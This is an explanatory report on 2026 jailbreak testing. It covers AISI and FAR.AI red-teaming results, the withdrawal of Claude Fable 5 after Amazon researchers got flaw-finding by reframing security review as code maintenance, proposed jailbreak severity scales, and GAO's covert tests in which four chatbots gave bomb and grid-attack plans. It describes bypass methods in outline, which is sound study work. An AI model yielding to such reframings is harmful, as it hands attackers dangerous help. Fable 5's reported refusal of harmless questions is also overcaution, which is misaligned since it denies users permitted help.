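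OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that its cybersecurity safeguards are weaker than its biology safeguards. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases.

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of about 80 years of computing time on one Nvidia A100 chip. With the best jailbreak it found, an attacker could at first complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI's fixes, the figure fell to zero. OpenAI can evidently fix a vulnerability once it knows about it, but AISI kept finding others. In February 2026, AISI announced that automated attacks had also succeeded against the strongest classifiers.

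With only its own training as a safeguard, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of OpenAI's severe biology prompts, down from 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless biology questions, 1.1% compared with 8.3%. In a separate test, described in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Sol answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. The two organisations' percentages aren't directly comparable, because SecureBio may draw the line between safe and dangerous questions differently from OpenAI. But they suggest that OpenAI made Sol more useful to biologists partly by relying more on its classifiers.

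### The cost of breaking four models

AISI's December report does not name the two systems behind the 40-fold figure, and the institute's experts adapt their methods to each target. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, instead ran the same set of attacks on four named models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports results as of mid-July for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

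The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them systematically. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The forbidden requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

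| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of breaking its safeguards for cyberattacks alone at $24.

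The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and Sol is a statistical lower bound on what a random search for a universal jailbreak would cost, if one exists; nobody broke either model for that amount. In outline, if three random attacks in every thousand worked, a run of 1,000 would fail completely only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A thousand failures suggest that working attacks are rarer than that, and that an attacker would have to pay for hundreds of failed attempts first. Timm and colleagues' full calculation is more elaborate, but any bound of this kind depends on how long the testers searched, and twice as many failures would roughly double it.

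FAR.AI describes the spread as more than a hundredfold. On these figures, the two strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok and about 50 times as much as Gemini. All the amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI warns that these amounts are not market prices.

### How Sol could pass one test and fail the other

AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in every round, while FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on the model and found no universal jailbreak. These results can both be true because FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. Timm and colleagues chose to exclude methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's responses until it works, which are powerful but often more complex and expensive. AISI's experts had hours to work on one target and could see the classifiers' verdicts, so they could learn from each failure.

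Timing may also have helped. AISI attacked successive versions of the safeguards before launch, and by the time of FAR.AI's July results, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. Those results also came after the repair of a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 that had led the US government to restrict that model in June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

The same happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but AISI's experts had found one in six hours. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, their time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for Sol. That bound applies to someone who searches at random through known techniques, and a skilled person who can adapt may spend much less.

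FAR.AI's results are therefore good evidence that a casual attacker using public techniques would struggle against the two strongest models. We can't infer much from them about a patient expert, and AISI's results suggest that such a person would often succeed.

### Better safeguards and the weakest model

Safeguards appear to be improving, and the best-defended systems have become harder for amateurs to break. In 2024, basic jailbreaks worked on the models AISI tested. By July 2026, two of the four models in FAR.AI's study withstood a large sample of attacks that FAR.AI had built mostly from public techniques.

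The evidence of progress against experts is weaker. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to break the harder system's safeguards in the 2025 report, six for GPT-5.5, and often only hours for Sol. The first figure is for biology and the others are for hacking, so they can't show that progress has stopped. Davies also says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so safeguards could have improved even if the time needed to break them stayed roughly constant.

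Not every new model has better safeguards than the one before. Using expert-guided attacks, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI seems to have fixed the safeguards for biology but not for the other subjects, which fits AISI's view that robustness comes from deliberate work on particular problems.

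The more pessimistic reading is that the weakest public model determines the risk. Someone whose request one chatbot refuses can try another, so an attacker only has to pay for breaking the cheapest one. That cost is $58 in FAR.AI's study, and it would stay the same if Anthropic and OpenAI made their safeguards ten times stronger. However, switching models takes time, and each failed attempt gives a company's security staff another chance to notice.

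This argument assumes that any of the four models would serve the attacker's purpose. If only the most capable model can give the help someone needs, an easy jailbreak for a weaker one is no use to them. The attacker's task is therefore only as hard as jailbreaking the least protected model that can give that help. FAR.AI's count of successful jailbreaks doesn't show which models can, because it doesn't measure uplift. AISI's competition data give some reason to worry, since they suggest that a company can build a very capable model without comparably strong safeguards.

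AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and some later developers will protect their models badly. But it thinks strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which software makers can fix flaws and governments can prepare. Its December report put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading commercial ones, which suggests roughly how long the delay might last, though it could end much sooner if even one leading company had weak safeguards.

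FAR.AI thinks this weakness is fixable, because every successful attack in its study belonged to a known class that other companies already defend against. Developers may be able to catch up quickly. In a later test by Gray Swan, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection better than any other model, and attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This result doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found on weapons and cyberattacks. Results still varied widely between developers, and an open-weight model from Nvidia failed 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

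FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on defences that some companies already use, and suggests that governments could require it in public contracts. This would do little to stop experts like those at AISI, but it would put pressure on the companies with the weakest safeguards. A modest improvement at those companies would do the most to raise the minimum an attacker has to spend.

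## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a reported bypass

A few weeks before Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks, a US government order over one reported bypass led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all customers worldwide. In June, people argued about how dangerous the bypass was, and much of the evidence that would settle the question is not public.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June. It also gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company had withheld an earlier version, Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to stop ordinary customers from using much the same ability.

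On Thursday night, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had good reason not to exaggerate a flaw in Fable 5. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

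Accounts of Friday, 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

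On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

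### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays her account. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review it for security problems but repaired it when they presented the job as ordinary maintenance. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws were.

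Officials feared that the bypass gave the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the government warned Anthropic about the flaw, Dario Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the administration then acted reluctantly (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

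Anthropic responded that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the flaws were minor, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the leading companies would have to stop releasing new ones. This is a good argument against a general rule, because every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, but it is a weaker answer to the officials, who were worried about what people could get from the model through this particular jailbreak.

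Anthropic's description of the finding became more serious over the following weeks. Its June 12 statement said only that the technique identified flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and security staff do write such demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real. But developing exploits is on the company's list of tasks that Fable 5 should refuse, so at least one answer seems to have gone further than Anthropic intended.

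*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that AISI had meanwhile taken only hours to develop its own bypass for single exchanges. After two more days of work, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row using tools, according to SiliconANGLE. This result may be more worrying than Amazon's finding, because serious hacking takes many steps, but it required days of dedicated work by specialists. It is unclear whether the result influenced the order.

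### Claims that rest on Anthropic's account

Anthropic's most important defence is that weaker models could do the same things. The company says it tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and that all three found the flaws described in Amazon's report. It says every model it tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no new capabilities.

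Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it badly needed a reassuring answer. Other experts support the general point. About 100 security professionals said in an open letter, organised by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders. Moussouris signed the letter, so it is not fully independent of her review. As Kahn describes them, both rely on professional judgement about what such models can do, and neither involved rerunning Amazon's test on other models.

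The flaws in Amazon's report were easy enough for weaker models to find, so they can't show whether the same technique would have made Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss. Testing that would require trying the technique on harder code and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. The officials were right to worry if Fable 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, but Anthropic was right to call the finding minor if Fable 5's classifiers intervened as the work became more dangerous. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's description suggests the same, but the tests the company describes cover only the flaws in the report.

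The public also has only Anthropic's account of what the government's own testers concluded. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards used before and after the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was much vaguer, saying that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. If CAISI did rate the original safeguards so highly, the emergency order from its own department is harder to justify.

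Anthropic is also the source of the claim that its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI independently verified this, but Anthropic's announcement does not attribute any figure to CAISI. The figure also covers only one technique, so it gives little indication of how the classifier would handle a new variation.

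Some people suspected that the order had more to do with politics than with the bypass. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. An official told Axios that the administration left other models alone because they did not reach the bar that Mythos had set. Bad relations may well have made both sides quicker to assume the worst, but they are not evidence of how dangerous the bypass was.

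### Whether export law fits such an order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China. But an order that covered every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it was also the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

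The main legal difficulty is that using a chatbot may not count as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. That rule fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights (its trained parameters). It fits a customer much less well, because the customer sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology.

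The government could respond that access to Fable 5 gives away part of its technology, because rivals can train their own model on large numbers of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country doesn't cover a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model's answers probably isn't a release either, even if someone could use them to copy the model.

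The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself restricted people from every country. It did not explain what military intelligence use the models would have.

Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's dangerous answers. Export rules cover information needed to develop certain restricted items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones, which is the same factual dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls have not traditionally covered it.

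Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and examine the details later. That is reasonable for a short emergency, but an export order is an odd tool against misuse because it sorts users by nationality, and an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order cut off Americans too only because Anthropic had no quick way to determine its users' nationalities.

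R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only with physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can track. A model that runs only on its developer's servers has something like a chokepoint, which is why Fable 5 could be withdrawn in less than five hours. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be warranted but need clear rules and consistent standards. Only days before the order, Amodei had similarly written that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how the government had used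 this power than about whether it should have such a power.

### The safety margin and its price

In a post published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups and explains how the classifiers should handle each. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Group | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
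| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks, developing exploits, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The blocked requests in the low-risk group make up most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company knows they are probably harmless but blocks them because a classifier that stops only clearly dangerous requests will let some of those through. The margin also limits the harm from a small lapse, because a person who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was never very dangerous. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category. Moussouris goes further and says that helping someone repair their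 code isn't a bypass.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models, and users noticed at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking the model "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being passed to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has separate safeguards for biology, which were also very cautious. The Resilient Cyber article reports the same experience from using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

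Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. Take an illustrative case in which people send a model 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful. If harmful requests were a hundred times as common, they would still make up only about 9% of blocked requests.

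Now suppose the company widens the margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. On average, it stops about one more harmful request and blocks another 200,000 harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what that harmful request could lead to. It could easily be worthwhile if the request would help someone attack a hospital network, but it would be a waste if the attacker could get the same answer from a search engine.

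A better classifier can ease the tradeoff. At the 0.05% false-alarm rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported, the classifier in the first example would wrongly block 5,000 requests instead of 100,000. That rate was not measured on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately made more cautious.

The June repair widened the margin again. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was too pessimistic about whether the bypass could be fixed but right about the effect on defenders.

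When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, so the user normally gets a weaker answer instead of none. But Anthropic also says Opus 4.8 could find every flaw in Amazon's report. If so, the new classifier adds almost no protection in cases like Amazon's, because the user can get the same help from Opus 4.8. It would be useful mainly for harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the bypass was ever used to find any.

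### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute escalated so quickly partly because companies and governments had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

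An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results to get a level:

- Capability gain is the draft's name for uplift, measured against the tools that already exist.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the technique works for. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
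- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A published one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy or famous it is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

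Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model found it today, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

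The bypass would rate as serious on at least two of the axes. It took almost no skill with AI models, and anyone can now find the technique because newspapers have described it. It also worked on several flaws, so its breadth was above zero. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0. If the officials were right that it gave access to Mythos-level hacking, the gain is large and the bypass belongs near the top of the scale.

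The scale therefore can't settle the argument, but it does show that the argument depends on whether Amazon found anything new. An independent laboratory could test this by running the same technique on easy and hard code, with several models, and publishing the results. On 26 June, CNAS proposed a similar process, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from different companies and match the government's response to the severity. If that process had existed in June, officials might have had an answer within days.

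CNAS also proposed its own four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting material is) and diffusion. Anthropic's list does not include depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long agent task. Depth would help distinguish Amazon's finding from AISI's, which sometimes worked over several steps, and from the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol, which lasted through long hacking tasks. Anthropic's scale covers some of this under breadth, because a technique that works for many tasks is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

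### Criticism and a later version

The moving baseline makes sense for a single jailbreak but can give odd results across the industry. Suppose five companies sell models with the same weakness. A jailbreak of any one model adds nothing to what an attacker can get from the other four, so each jailbreak scores zero and no company has an urgent reason to act. Yet if all five fixed the weakness, attackers would lose something valuable. As public models get better at hacking, more jailbreaks will score zero even though the total danger has grown.

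Other critics worry that companies score the jailbreaks of their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), the latter of whom runs FAR.AI, argue that companies have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They support the CJS draft as a public standard but want an independent body to apply it. In the meantime, they suggest letting researchers appeal a company's grade. Amazon's finding illustrates the problem, since the model's developer also produced the main evidence for the finding's low score.

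They also praise the reporting programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the episode. Anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Submitters can also report the jailbreak to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and its programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is still much more secretive.

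Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws. Many organisations fixed flaws with high CVSS scores first, even though the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected computer matters. A jailbreak score could mislead people in the same way. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can do far less damage than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers, but the same technique would get the same score in both cases. Resilient Cyber favours having an independent organisation maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a security non-profit whose own scoring project the author helped to found.

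The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. It has nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and like the draft it measures capability gain against what existing tools can do. A score of 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. Amazon's finding would therefore score 0 on this axis if Anthropic's account of it is right, and 3 if the officials' account is right.

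The forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that companies should still handle it through their normal procedures. This partly addresses the concern about five companies with the same weakness, though those procedures may be slow. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the framework before then. OpenAI's involvement gives the framework a better chance of becoming a common standard than a scale drafted by Anthropic and its partners, but the companies that sell the models would still control it.

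### Anthropic's commitments to the US government

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made several promises to the US government. It will give officials expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Its technical staff will work beside the government's testers. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the safeguards it builds in response. Officials will see its reports on malicious users before the public does. The company will also set up teams for joint research, provide computing power for government tests and help develop a voluntary industry security standard.

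Anthropic is creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. If it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid, it will immediately start deploying temporary protections.

Early access alone probably would not have prevented the events of June. Anthropic says it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, AISI and others for thousands of hours before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Amazon's researchers then found the bypass within days. Either the earlier testers missed a very simple technique, or somebody knew about it and thought it unimportant. More testing would help in the first case, but the second would require agreeing in advance on which findings matter.

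The promises to share information quickly and test safeguards together are more relevant to what went wrong, because the two sides spent 12 June arguing over a report whose severity they had never assessed together. But they are voluntary and don't specify what happens if the government's testers object to a release and Anthropic disagrees. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer. The promises also cover only the US government, although the order cut off users in every country. Other governments gained no right to test the next model or to be consulted before the US withdraws it.

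## US auditors' covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies that built them. AISI and CAISI usually test safeguards with the developer's help. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots and obtained information for planning a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to its report *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October and made public on 18 November.

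GAO normally reviews the federal government's work. It tested the chatbots because Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked it to describe how people could use commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's report makes no recommendations because the products it examines belong to private companies.

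### How GAO ran the tests

GAO used surveys and web traffic data to choose four widely used US chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, an explosive device meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario, so each chatbot was tested once. Random assignment kept investigators from giving the easier scenario to a chatbot they expected to do badly.

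When a chatbot refused to help, the investigators tried common ways of getting past its safeguards. They based their plans on the chatbots' answers as well as outside sources and their own experience. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the GAO report, said in an interview published by the agency that experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. For safety reasons, the investigators changed some of the checks and did not test every instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

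The investigators got a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO withheld its prompts, its bypass techniques and the technical instructions the chatbots gave. It also labelled the chatbots A to D, so readers can't tell which one produced which plan.

This secrecy makes the tests harder to copy and the findings harder to check. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic told GAO it could not verify the findings. In an October letter quoted by Scripps News, the company asked for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Security researchers often avoid this problem by giving a company the full details in private. Months after the tests, Anthropic apparently still lacked some of the information it needed to fix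 the weakness.

### What the chatbots produced

Two chatbots gave information for building and detonating a bomb, and the other two gave information for attacking electrical substations. All four suggested specific locations. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time, while one substation plan included only a season and the other included no timing, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

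GAO's table lists a drone as the weapon in Platform C's grid plan and firearms in Platform D's. CBS News and Scripps News also report one plan of each kind, but FedScoop writes that both chatbots suggested drones.

GAO judged the plans "largely viable", although it found several mistakes. One proposed date did not match the event it was meant to coincide with. Other answers contained inaccurate maps or failed to account for physical barriers. These mistakes offer little protection against a person who checks the answers.

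GAO wrote that if its staff had been malicious and had carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm" to the country's security and economy. That claim goes further than GAO's tests, which assessed whether the chatbots' information could help someone plan an attack. GAO also says that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond what the chatbots supplied, such as whether the attacker could obtain materials without attracting attention.

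### How the safeguards responded

All four chatbots' safeguards reacted at some point. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors, IBTimes UK reports. Removing an answer doesn't help much if the user has already read or copied it. A late suspension can still be useful if it leads the company to warn the police before anyone acts.

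The refusals show that the safeguards caught at least some of the dangerous requests. A company that has blocked several such requests from one account has good reason to restrict that account or review its other conversations. The tests suggest that in spring 2026 the companies responded to blocked requests too slowly or too leniently, at least for the two kinds of attack GAO chose.

SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), the company behind Grok, gave GAO a partial explanation. It said that it moderates some accounts differently from others, and that the paid US accounts the investigators used are lower risk than free or foreign ones. Paying customers are easier to identify, which may deter some people from misusing a chatbot. But someone in the United States who is planning an attack can also buy a subscription, so payment is a weak reason to relax safeguards on questions about bombs.

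AISI's tests did not establish whether testers need inside information to succeed. GAO's investigators had none, because they worked without the companies' knowledge, and they still succeeded with common techniques.

GAO did not test biology, which companies tend to defend more heavily than other subjects. A successful test on conventional explosives is therefore weak evidence of how well the same chatbots protect information on biological weapons.

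Anthropic does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by lying about the purpose of a request. It told GAO that this is why it relies on defence in depth. OpenAI says its models should refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. But the user supplies most of the context. Walsh thinks working out the reason behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that a more capable model would often fail too.

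### Whether a web search would have done as well

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline. The agency did not test what its investigators could have done without a chatbot, so it could not measure how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concedes that the details the chatbots gave "were not novel" and that many of them are on the internet. But it also writes that it took only hours, with the chatbots' help, to complete plans that "could have taken weeks or months". Much of the danger GAO describes therefore comes from the time saved, which it did not measure.

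The claim about speed is plausible because chatbots are good at collecting scattered information and arranging it into a plan. GAO says they could also suggest ideas that basic research would not easily find. But experienced investigators might have written a workable plan in a day or two with a search engine.

To find out, GAO could have given its scenarios to a second group of investigators who had only the internet, and asked experts to grade both groups' plans without knowing which group wrote each one. Researchers have run a controlled trial of this kind on laboratory work in biology.

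Even if a chatbot greatly shortens the planning of an attack, it may not shorten the whole project by much. If, for illustration, an attack took four weeks to plan and eight weeks to prepare, cutting the planning to one day would shorten the project by about a third, from twelve weeks to a little over eight. The effect would be larger if many would-be attackers give up during planning, because the chatbot might then increase the number who get as far as preparing an attack. Four tests by government investigators can't show how many would-be attackers give up at that stage.

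### Who contributed what to the plans

OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO referred the company to additional information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. It added that it aimed to examine how people could use commercial AI maliciously.

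GAO's answer reasonably defends its finding about safeguards. If a chatbot gives information that it should have withheld, its safeguards have failed, even if the tester wrote the rest of the plan. But the answer doesn't settle how useful the chatbot was. The investigators may have known which questions to ask and which responses to distrust, so a novice with the same chatbot could have ended up with a much worse plan.

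The comparison that Anthropic wanted would also have largely answered OpenAI. If similar investigators had produced an equally good plan without ChatGPT, that would have suggested that most of the original plan's quality came from the investigators. A much worse plan would have suggested that ChatGPT was more to blame.

### OpenAI's replay on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the tests and sent the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It said three of the original responses fell short of its policies, or about 0.9% if all three were among the 325.

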